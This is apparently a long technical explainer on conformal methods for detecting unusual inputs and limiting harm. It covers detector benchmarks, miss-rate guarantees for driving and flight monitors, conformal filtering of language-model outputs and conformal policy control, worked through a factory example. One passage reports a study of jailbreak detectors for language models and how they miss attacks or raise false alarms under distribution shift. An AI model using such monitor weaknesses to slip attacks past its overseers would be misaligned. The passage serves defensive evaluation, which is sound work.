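ASH has the highest AUROC of all 18 detectors on the far images for ImageNet-200, but on the near images for CIFAR-10 it is more than 16 points behind the nearest-neighbour detector. RankFeat does reasonably well on CIFAR-10 but worse than chance in the last column, where the novel images should be easy to detect. A factory that picked its detector from one of these columns could easily get one that is bad at catching the factory's own faults.

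### When the test set is flattering

An AUROC also depends on which good images are in the test set. Novello and colleagues demonstrated the underlying sampling variation with more than 530,000 spare photographs of house numbers. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining photographs. The rates varied around 10%, closely following the beta distribution that the theory predicts.

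The same scatter can make a detector look better or worse than it is. The detector with the highest score on a benchmark is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck.

To guard against this, Novello and colleagues replace the measured false-alarm rate at each threshold with an upper limit. They get the limits from the corrections of Bates and colleagues, so all the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Recomputing the area under the curve with these limits gives the *conformal AUROC*, and applying the limit to FPR@TPR95 gives the conformal FPR@TPR95.

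With δ at 1%, the correction lowered the AUROC of the OpenOOD detectors by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour detector fell from 90.7% to 89.7% on the near images for CIFAR-10, and from 81.8% to 80.3% on those for ImageNet-200. These drops are small, but Novello and colleagues point out that the best methods often lead by only a fraction of a point. On ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets with generally much smaller test sets, the corrections were larger and more variable, even at the looser δ of 5%.

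The correction affected the detectors similarly, so it rarely changes which one looks best. It is mainly useful in certification, where an engineer needs a false-alarm figure that is unlikely to be too low. It can also matter more at a strict threshold than the drop in AUROC suggests. For example, with 1,000 calibration points, the Simes correction can raise a small p-value by 50% or more.

The guarantee covers only the good images. Novello and colleagues still take the detection rate directly from the novel images in the test set, so it can overstate how well a detector works if those images are few or unusually easy to detect.

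### Two recent tests

Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, report detection rates at a controlled false-alarm rate using data on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They took networks trained to reconstruct only the ordinary jets that dominate collider data, and scored each jet by its reconstruction error. They set the threshold with 500 more ordinary jets. The false-alarm rate stayed close to its target for all three networks tested.

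Detection varied with the type of unusual jet. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one network caught about 75% of jets from decays that produce leptons (electrons or muons here), which make a jet look very different from the training data. It did worst on jets from a Higgs boson decaying into two gluons. For every type, this network became less sensitive when a jet contained many particles, probably because the network has more ways to rebuild a crowded jet as an ordinary one. Araz and Spannowsky could find these weaknesses because the simulations had labels for every type of jet, which a search for an unknown particle does not have.

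In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's representation inside the language model with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. They set its threshold with 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms. On benign prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model.

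The simple cutoff used here omits the n + 1 correction, but with 200 prompts this adds only about half a percentage point on average. Sampling error typically adds or removes about 1.5 points, so most of the excess must come from the difference between curated prompts and real ones, which breaks exchangeability.

On Llama-2, one of the four language models, MTK with the Dolly threshold caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families, but it also flagged 24% of the benign prompts from real users. Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but detectors then missed many of the attacks in some families, in some cases despite a high AUROC. Changing the stored examples to catch more attacks from one family could make a detector catch fewer from others.

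Tehabsim and colleagues also found that the prompts in one attack family all made the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. A detector could do well on hundreds of these prompts by recognising that one request, so the team built a replacement set of 850 prompts, each with a different request.

### Calibrating on known-bad inputs

The factory can get a guarantee about misses if it has examples of what it wants to catch. It applies the usual ranking argument to the bad examples instead of the good ones. It takes m photographs of cracked brackets that it didn't use to build the score, and chooses the highest miss rate it will accept, ε. It then multiplies m + 1 by ε, rounds down to get ℓ, and flags every bracket that scores at least as high as the ℓ-th lowest of the cracked ones. With 40 cracked brackets and ε at 5%, ℓ is 2. If a new cracked bracket is exchangeable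 with those 40, it scores below the second lowest of them, and is therefore missed, with probability at most 2/41, or 4.9%.

This threshold limits misses but not false alarms. The factory can compare it with the ordinary threshold, which it sets with good photographs. If the threshold for cracked brackets is higher, any value between the two meets both targets. If it is lower, no single threshold on this score meets both, and the factory has to send brackets with scores between the two thresholds to an inspector or relax one of the targets.

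Luo, Zhao and colleagues use this approach for robot warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. A simulator predicts what will happen next, a score measures how safe the prediction looks, and the threshold comes from past situations that turned out to be unsafe. For a miss rate of ε, the method needs more than 1/ε − 1 unsafe examples to avoid warning all the time. In practice they recommend about 1.5/ε − 1, or roughly 30 examples for a 5% miss rate.

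To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of unsafe situations, a fixed warning system would have to catch 59 out of 59. Catching 30 out of 30 would not be enough. The conformal method needs fewer examples because its guarantee is marginal, meaning that the miss rate averages at most 5% over many possible calibration sets. Luo and colleagues argue that this may satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, because failures can be correlated and many cars could miss dangers at the same time.

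The first experiment tested the method on two collections of recorded driving, using one random trajectory from each scene because trajectories within a scene are related. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples, misses stayed within the guaranteed limit, and on one collection false alarms were well below 1%. A second experiment predicted when a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. Raising ε from 5% to 10% increased the share of failures missed from 5% to 10% and reduced false alarms from 11% to 4% of successful grasps.

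The bound still holds if unsafe situations become more or less common, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples. The bound doesn't cover new kinds of danger. If the calibration set contains only collisions with other cars, the miss rate for collisions with cyclists could be anything.

A simulator can sometimes supply the unsafe examples. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for pilots testing an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until they had 50 flights in which the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and scores the prediction by whether it is closer to states from unsafe flights or safe ones. It then compares this score with those of the 50 unsafe flights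 and warns the pilot if the danger looks high enough.

The miss rate stayed below the chosen limit in tests on 500 further simulated flights, repeated with ten different training sets. Removing the prediction step caused more false alarms on safe flights. A simpler score based directly on the predicted sideways acceleration did better than the full method, but requires knowing the safety limit in advance.

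The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's parameters are a random draw from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Feldman and colleagues used a simplified linear flight model and tested the monitor only in simulation. If the real aircraft behaves in ways the model can't reproduce, the 50 simulated failures are weak evidence of how often the monitor will miss a real failure.

### Using a pile that contains some novel inputs

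A factory without labelled defects may still have a week of unchecked photographs that includes some. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, show how to set a threshold for a target detection rate by comparing such a pile with a clean set. Let F₀(u), F_m(u) and F_a(u) be the shares of clean, unchecked and novel inputs that score at or below u, and let π be the share of novel inputs in the pile. Since the pile is a mixture,

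$$F_a(u) = \frac{F_m(u) - (1-\pi)\,F_0(u)}{\pi}$$

F_a(u) is the miss rate at threshold u, and every term on the right of the equation except π can be measured. Suppose π is 2%, and 99% of clean photographs and 97.4% of unchecked ones score at or below u. The miss rate is then (0.974 − 0.98 × 0.99)/0.02, or 19%. The factory can lower u until the estimated miss rate falls to its target.

Dividing by a small π magnifies errors. If the factory had measured 97.6% instead of 97.4%, the estimated miss rate would be 29%. The finite-sample guarantee therefore takes a lot of data. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presents it for clean and unchecked sets of n examples each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate exceeds its target by no more than ε if the scores have continuous distributions and

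$$n \ge \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^{2}$$

With δ and ε both at 5%, the theorem's guarantee requires about 71,000 examples in each set if 20% of the pile is novel, and about 8.6 million if 2% is. Smaller sets may work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The factory also needs to know π or an upper limit for it. In the example above, assuming π is 4% would raise the estimated miss rate from 19% to 59%. The factory would then lower its threshold more than necessary, which causes extra false alarms but keeps the detection guarantee. Assuming π is 1.7% would give an estimated miss rate of 5%, and the factory would wrongly think its threshold was low enough.

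Dietterich notes that scores alone can't identify π in general. A pile with a few novel inputs that all look very unusual can have the same scores as a pile with many novel inputs that look mostly ordinary. Under further assumptions, one can estimate a lower limit on π with high probability, but the detection guarantee needs an upper limit. An inspector could provide one by checking a random sample. If none of 300 sampled photographs shows anything novel, the factory can be 95% confident that π is at most 1%, as long as the inspector can recognise every novelty.

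The method also assumes that the good photographs in the pile come from the same distribution as the clean set, and that future novel inputs will resemble those in the pile. If the lighting changed between the two collections, the formula would wrongly attribute the lighting's effect on photographs of sound brackets to defects.

### Limiting the bad share of what the system accepts

With labelled examples of both good and bad results, the factory can instead limit how much of what it accepts is bad. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, do this for the outputs of large AI models, such as written answers or medical reports. They start with outputs that someone has compared with a trusted reference and marked as good or bad. Part of this data trains a predictor g of whether an output is good, and the other n outputs form the calibration set. A new output z gets the p-value

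$$p(z) = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : \text{output } i \text{ is bad and } g(z_i) \ge g(z) \,\}}{n+1}$$

A small p-value now favours acceptance, because few bad outputs looked as promising as this one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects which outputs in a batch to accept, keeping the expected share of bad outputs among those accepted at or below a chosen target. The rest can go to a person.

The guarantee holds with any predictor, but a poor one leads to few accepted outputs. In a test on trivia questions, about half of the answers from the language model OPT-13B were wrong, and the method accepted almost nothing at a 5% error target. Fewer than a quarter of the answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat were wrong, and the method accepted about half of the correct ones at the same target. Accepting all answers to which the model assigned at least a 95% chance of being right led to more errors than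 the target allowed.

Gui and colleagues also tested the method on computer-written reports of chest X-rays. A report counted as good if an automatic labelling tool found that it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. The share of bad reports among those accepted stayed within its target, and about 500 reference reports were enough for the method to be useful. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the tool's labels, and Gui and colleagues acknowledge that these can disagree with human evaluators. A report could also count as good while being wrong about the two findings that matter most.

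The new outputs must be exchangeable with the labelled ones, including in their mix of good and bad. If bad outputs become five times as common after calibration, the method will underestimate the number of bad outputs above any given score by a factor of five. The warning systems of Luo and colleagues don't have this problem, but their guarantee limits only the share of dangers missed, so they will still miss more dangers if the number of dangers rises.

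## Using the constraint to limit what a system does

The simplest way to use the in-distribution constraint is to hand flagged inputs to a person. This works when there is time for review, as when an inspector checks a bracket. A car approaching a pedestrian doesn't have that time, so it needs a fallback that is safe without human help.

### A car that switches to a cautious mode

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents such a fallback, built in simulation. The controller, SODA-MPC, predicts where a pedestrian will walk, plans a path for the car, follows it for a fifth of a second and then plans again. Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the previous 14. The nonconformity score measures how much the ten predictions disagree, using their variance in the direction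 where they vary most.

While the score is at or below the threshold, the car avoids the average predicted path. When the score exceeds the threshold, the car ignores the predictions and avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 metres per second, a fast run. This fallback doesn't depend on predicting what the pedestrian will do, but it makes the car very cautious. At that speed a pedestrian can cross the 7.2-metre road in 1.6 seconds, which leaves the car little room to plan a way past.

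The data were 110 recorded walks across a road. Contreras and colleagues kept ten for testing, took one random moment from each of the other 100 for calibration, and trained the networks on the rest of those 100 walks. They set the threshold at the 97th smallest of the 100 calibration scores, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 4/101, or about 4%. In half of the simulations the pedestrian followed one of the test walks, and in the other half the pedestrian followed one for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, a scenario Contreras and colleagues call "insurance fraud".

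SODA-MPC never hit the pedestrian, and it got past an ordinary pedestrian in 60% of runs. A version that always trusted the predictions got past in 70% of runs but had collisions with the fraudster. A version that always used the cautious mode had no collisions but consistently failed to reach its destination. With ten runs of each kind, the gap between 60% and 70% is one run, and ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%.

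The monitor flagged the fraudster in 210 of 230 checks, or 91.3%. All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian changed direction, so each time the car took about 0.4 seconds to react. If the car is still travelling at its starting speed of 10 metres per second, the gap closes by about 6 metres in that time. The pedestrian started about 40 metres away, which left enough room for the delay, but a shorter distance might not have.

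### What α costs

The level α sets how often ordinary inputs trigger the fallback. On ordinary walks, 12 of 270 checks (4.4%) raised a false alarm, close to the 4% target. But the monitor runs 27 checks during a crossing, so each ordinary pedestrian should trigger about one false alarm on average. Each alarm puts the car in cautious mode for at least a fifth of a second.

The 4% target is a little doubtful. The calibration moments came from 100 different walks, but the networks had trained on neighbouring moments from the same walks. The networks would probably disagree less about those walks than about a new pedestrian's walk, which would make the threshold too low. Given the measured rate, the effect was probably small, but 270 checks on ten walks are too few to rule out a moderate excess.

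Contreras and colleagues also tested the monitor with Trajectron++, a much larger prediction model, on recorded city traffic. They again calibrated it to a false-alarm rate of about 4% on single moments, but flagged a pedestrian's whole trajectory if any moment in it exceeded the threshold. The monitor caught 91.7% of the altered trajectories and flagged 13.9% of the ordinary ones. Calibrating on each trajectory's highest score, as with the factory's video clips, would have kept false alarms near 4%, but the higher threshold would probably have caught fewer of the altered trajectories.

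Lowering α reduces needless switches but usually makes detection slower or less reliable. The right balance depends on the consequences of switching to the fallback. An extra inspection takes the factory a minute, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause an accident. The fallback also relies on assumptions that can fail, since a cyclist can exceed 4.5 metres per second. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious mode may be too conservative in a crowd.

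### Choosing the best of many accepted actions

In these examples the inputs come from outside, and the system only decides whether to trust them. The constraint offers much less protection when the system generates many options and picks the one it rates highest.

Suppose the factory lets a program choose its casting machine's settings, such as metal temperature and cooling time. The known-good data are settings that experienced operators used. About 1% of them produced brittle brackets, but these bad settings look ordinary and get ordinary p-values. They also save time, so the program always predicts that they will perform best.

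The program draws 100 candidates from the same distribution as the operators' settings, discards any that fail the conformal test, and uses the best of the rest. The chance that at least one of 100 candidates is brittle is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

and whenever there is a brittle candidate, the program picks a brittle one. The operators made brittle brackets 1% of the time, and the program makes them 63% of the time. Every candidate came from the good distribution, and the conformal test worked as promised.

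A stricter test wouldn't help much, because it removes brittle and sound settings in about the same proportion. The test depends on where each setting lies, so it can't correct how often the program uses that setting. Monitoring the sequence of chosen settings could reveal a change in their distribution, but by then the factory would have cast many brittle brackets.

### A cap on how much likelier an action can become

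The repair is to limit the probabilities of actions as well as the actions themselves. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let π₀ be a *safe policy*, one whose rate of harm is known and acceptable, such as the operators' habits. Let π be the new policy, and h(a) the harm that action a does, which is never negative. If π never makes an action more than β times as likely as π₀ does, then

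$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \beta \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,h(a)$$

because each term on the left is at most β times the matching term on the right. Harm therefore rises at most β-fold, and nobody needs to know which actions are harmful. No looser cap gives the same protection against unknown harms. If the new policy made some action more than β times as likely, and that action were the only harmful one, harm would rise more than β-fold.

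Picking the best of N candidates satisfies this cap with β = N. The program can choose an action only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under π₀. With ten candidates, the program makes brittle brackets 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time, just below the bound of 10%. With 100 candidates, the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits how often the program makes them.

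The factory can therefore work out how many candidates its program may compare when it optimises. If the factory can tolerate brittle brackets 5% of the time and the operators' rate is 1%, the limit is five candidates. If the operators' rate were 0.01%, the limit would be 500.

When harm depends on a whole sequence of actions, the cap has to apply to the sequence. A program that makes each of 50 actions only 1.1 times as likely can make the full sequence 117 times as likely.

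### When to use a classifier and when to decline

The factory can apply the same reasoning to decide when to use its size classifier on unfamiliar photographs. Some AI alignment researchers call a classifier that follows the resulting rule a *conservative classifier*.

Suppose that using the classifier on photograph x has an unknown cost c(x), which averages at most 1 over the training distribution p_train. Sending a photograph to an inspector always costs k. The factory predicts that the next photograph will come from a distribution p_test, and it uses the classifier on photograph x with probability u(x). The expected cost of using the classifier is then

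$$\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,u(x)\,c(x)$$

The factory wants to keep this at or below a limit d, whatever the costs turn out to be. In the worst case, the classifier fails on only one kind of photograph, whose cost can then be as high as 1/p_train(x). The expected cost in that case is p_test(x)u(x)/p_train(x), which must not exceed d. To use the classifier as often as possible within this limit, the factory sets

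$$u(x) = \min\!\left(1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right)$$

So the classifier handles each kind of photograph at most d times as often as that kind occurs in training, the same cap as before.

The factory still has to choose d. A small increase in d raises the worst-case cost of using the classifier by the same amount. It also reduces inspection costs in proportion to k and to the share of training photographs that the rule still sometimes declines. The two effects balance when that share is 1/k. The best d is therefore the threshold of an in-distribution constraint that uses the likelihood ratio p_test/p_train as its score and sets α to 1/k. For example, if an inspection costs 100 times as much as an average use of the classifier, α should be 1%.

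For example, suppose 90% of the training photographs come from the day shift and 10% from the night shift, the two shifts will supply equal numbers from now on, and k is 5. The best d is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The classifier then handles every day photograph and 11% of the night ones, and the worst-case cost is 2.8 per photograph. Always using the inspector would cost 5, and so would always using the classifier in the worst case, because all of its errors might be on night photographs.

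When applied to many photographs, the rule replaces p_test(x) with the number of times the factory expects to see x. The rule then declines more often on kinds of photographs that are expected to be common but were rare in training.

Several problems remain open. The rule requires an accurate prediction of future inputs, assumes that the costs of separate decisions add up, and doesn't cover cases where today's decisions affect tomorrow's inputs. Dates cause the same trouble here as they do in choosing a score. The rule also has a small probability of using the classifier on any input that has a positive probability in training, however strange the input looks. This makes sense as protection against worst-case costs, but it is odd for a photograph that is obviously of a glove. It might be better to ask an inspector about some of the unfamiliar photographs in advance and add the answers to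 the training data.

### Reweighting what the safe policy recorded

The β-fold bound rests on a worst-case assumption about every action that becomes more likely. The factory can use a less pessimistic estimate if it has records of what its operators did and how the brackets turned out. But those records show the results of the operators' choices, and the factory wants to estimate the results of the program's choices.

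Statisticians call a change in the inputs *covariate shift* if the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Here the system causes the shift by using earlier data to decide what to try next. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) credits Clara Fannjiang and others with formalizing this in 2022 as *feedback covariate shift*, for a single round in which a model proposes new designs. The new designs depend on the old data, so they are not exchangeable with it.

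Drift from outside causes leaves engineers to estimate the likelihood ratios. With a self-inflicted shift they can often compute them, because the system knows how likely each policy was to choose each action. The expected harm of a new policy π is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\,h(a)\right]$$

so the factory can estimate it by weighting each record by its likelihood ratio.

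Suppose the operators cool 90% of brackets slowly and 10% fast. Of the slowly cooled brackets, 0.2% are brittle, compared with 8.2% of the fast-cooled ones, so the overall rate is 1%. If the program cools half of the brackets fast, each slow record gets weight 0.5/0.9 and each fast record gets weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted estimate of the brittle rate is then 4.2%, while the β-fold bound with β = 5 gives only an upper limit of 5%.

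This works for one policy that the factory fixes in advance. If the factory estimates the harm of many policies and deploys the most ambitious one that looks safe, it will tend to pick a policy whose harm it has underestimated. For example, if 50 policies all have a true harm rate of 6% and the estimates have independent errors of about 1 percentage point, the lowest estimate will typically be below 4%. Earlier weighted conformal methods have the same limitation, because they guarantee valid prediction sets for a fixed policy but not for one chosen using those sets.

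### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁, which may come from any training method. It blends the two by clipping:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a) = \frac{\min\bigl(\pi_1(a),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a)\bigr)}{\psi(\beta)}$$

where ψ(β) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

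Suppose the optimised policy cools 80% of brackets fast. The table shows the blended policies for several values of β.

| β | Cooled slowly | Cooled fast | Fast cooling compared with the safe policy | Brittle brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 90% | 10% | the same | 1.0% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 3.3 times as likely | 2.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 5 times as likely | 4.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 6 times as likely | 5.0% |
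| 8 | 20% | 80% | 8 times as likely | 6.6% |

At β = 2, fast cooling is five times as likely as under the safe policy, not twice. Clipping reduces the probability of fast cooling, but dividing by ψ(β) then scales all the probabilities back up. The likelihood ratio is therefore capped at β/ψ(β), which should replace β in the β-fold bound.

The system can draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with probability min(1, βπ₀(a)/π₁(a)), repeating until it accepts one. At β = 2 it accepts every slow setting and a quarter of the fast ones, so it needs 2.5 draws per action on average. This procedure doesn't require ψ(β), which is usually impossible to compute exactly when the actions are long sequences. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy instead tends to be more efficient. A user can change the tolerance without retraining either policy.

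### Searching from the safe side

The factory states the highest average harm it will tolerate, τ. The method then tries values of β in increasing order. For each one it computes the weights wᵢ of the n past records and the highest weight w_max that the next action could have, and checks whether

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,h_i + w_{\max}\,B}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{\max}} \;\le\; \tau$$

where hᵢ is the harm in record i and B is the greatest harm possible. The extra term treats the next action as a disaster with the highest possible weight, much as the extra 1 in a conformal p-value counts the new input. The search stops at the first β that fails and returns the last one that passed.

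The search direction matters because estimated harm doesn't always rise with β. It might exceed τ at β = 3 and fall below it again at β = 20. Standard conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss, searches from the aggressive end and would stop at β = 20. This method is valid only if moving towards the safe end can never increase the loss. If the search starts from the safe end instead, every value up to the chosen one has passed.

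Suppose the factory tolerates 5% brittle brackets and has 5,000 records that match the rates above. The estimate is 4.3% at β = 2 and 5.1% at β = 3, so the search stops at about β = 2.8. With 100 records, the extra term alone would add about 5.7 percentage points at β = 3, so the method would reject that policy even if none of the recorded brackets were brittle.

### The guarantee and its extra term

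Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm of the chosen policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \tau + \max(\tau,\, B-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε measures the stability of the search. It is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record in the data is swapped for another.

This term appears because the method has to choose β before it sees the next outcome. If it could choose β from the past records and the next action together, without knowing which came last, the weights would give the probability that each one was last, and average harm would be at most τ. The real method leaves out the last one, so the β it chooses depends slightly on which one that is. Clipping keeps this effect small, because multiplying β by some factor changes the probability of any action by at most that factor.

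They describe the method as provably enforcing the user's tolerance, but the extra term can be significant. With τ at 5% and B at 1, an ε of 1% raises the limit to 5.95%, and an ε of 10% raises it to 14.5%. In the factory example, replacing one sound, slowly cooled record with a brittle, fast-cooled one lowers the chosen β by about 5%. Most swaps change β far less, so the average change is much smaller. But the factory can't determine ε with certainty from its data, and ε could be large if there are few records or the harms are rare.

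The theorem also assumes exact weights, which aren't practical to compute. After several rounds, the records come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier records. Computing exact weights then means adding up the probabilities of every possible order of the data, and 20 records have more than 10¹⁸ orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They estimate w_max as the highest weight in a sample of proposed actions, but the sample could miss a rare action with a higher weight. In the first round, the factory could avoid this risk by using β/ψ(β) instead, which no weight can exceed, but it would still have to estimate ψ(β) from samples.

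Later rounds may use the previous blended policy as the reference instead of the original safe policy. The cap then applies to each round separately, so the policy can move further from the original over time.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the safe-to-aggressive search without controlling a policy. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions. Another model had split the answers into separate claims with confidence scores. The method drops claims below a confidence threshold and limits the average share of false claims among the rest. This share doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises, because dropping a true claim increases it. The search kept the average share at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%, and it retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with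 reference answers, so its mistakes affect the results.

The second experiment did control a policy, which selected the records a model learned from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The policy favored records for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and Prinster and colleagues set up the task so that these tended to break a constraint. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the model's error on test data fell. The controlled model was sometimes more accurate than an uncontrolled one. This gain in accuracy might not carry over to other tasks, because the records that broke the constraint also had noisier measurements by design.

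In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, like a protein that cells can't produce. The safe policy was trained on the results of an earlier search, and each round of feedback was used to train a more ambitious policy. The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% without control, but with control it stayed within the chosen tolerance while the proposals still improved in quality.

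Controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one at tolerances above 60%, probably because they wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences. This improvement is useful in a laboratory where a failure loses only one test, but nobody would accept a tolerance that high for collisions or brittle brackets. The experiments show that the control works when harm is common and easy to observe. They provide little evidence about tolerances like 0.1%, where the records would contain very few examples of harm.

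### What the method takes for granted

The method needs a starting policy whose risk is already within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues point out that any such policy will do, and that a user who knows little can set a loose tolerance. But someone has to establish the starting policy's risk. The factory would have to test the strength of 299 brackets and find none brittle to be 95% confident that its operators' rate of brittle brackets is below 1%. Checking that the brackets are typical wouldn't be enough, since typical brackets aren't always good ones.

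If the factory measures only brittleness, the calibration doesn't account for any other kind of harm, but the cap still gives some protection. If the operators' settings cause an unnoticed fault in 0.01% of brackets, a policy that makes no action more than six times as likely causes that fault in at most 0.06%. For the same reason, the method can't choose an action to which the safe policy gives zero probability, so it can find better combinations of what the operators already do but can't invent a new alloy.

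The likelihoods have to be computable. A language model can calculate the probability of any text it might write, but the factory's operators can't say how likely they were to choose 710 degrees. The factory would have to estimate their policy from records, and errors in that estimate weaken the guarantee. Long outputs are difficult even with exact probabilities, because small changes in each word's probability multiply into enormous ratios for the whole text.

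The situations in which the system acts must also stay the same. If the supplier changes the metal, fast cooling may produce more brittle brackets than it did in the records, and the weights don't correct for this. The system can cause such a change itself, for example if fast cooling gradually wears out the moulds. As a precaution, the factory can also run a conformal test on the situation, such as the composition of the metal, and return to the operators' settings whenever the test flags it. The cap then limits the program's choices in familiar situations, and the test catches some of the unfamiliar ones.

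The guarantee limits harm averaged over both situations and possible sets of records, so brackets from one mould can still be brittle far more often than the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues note that such a guarantee is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population than to deciding one particular case. They contrast it with *Seldonian algorithms*, which return a solution only when the data show with high confidence that it meets a constraint. Those algorithms protect better against an unlucky sample, but they can't make an existing unsafe policy safe to use by rejecting some of its actions.
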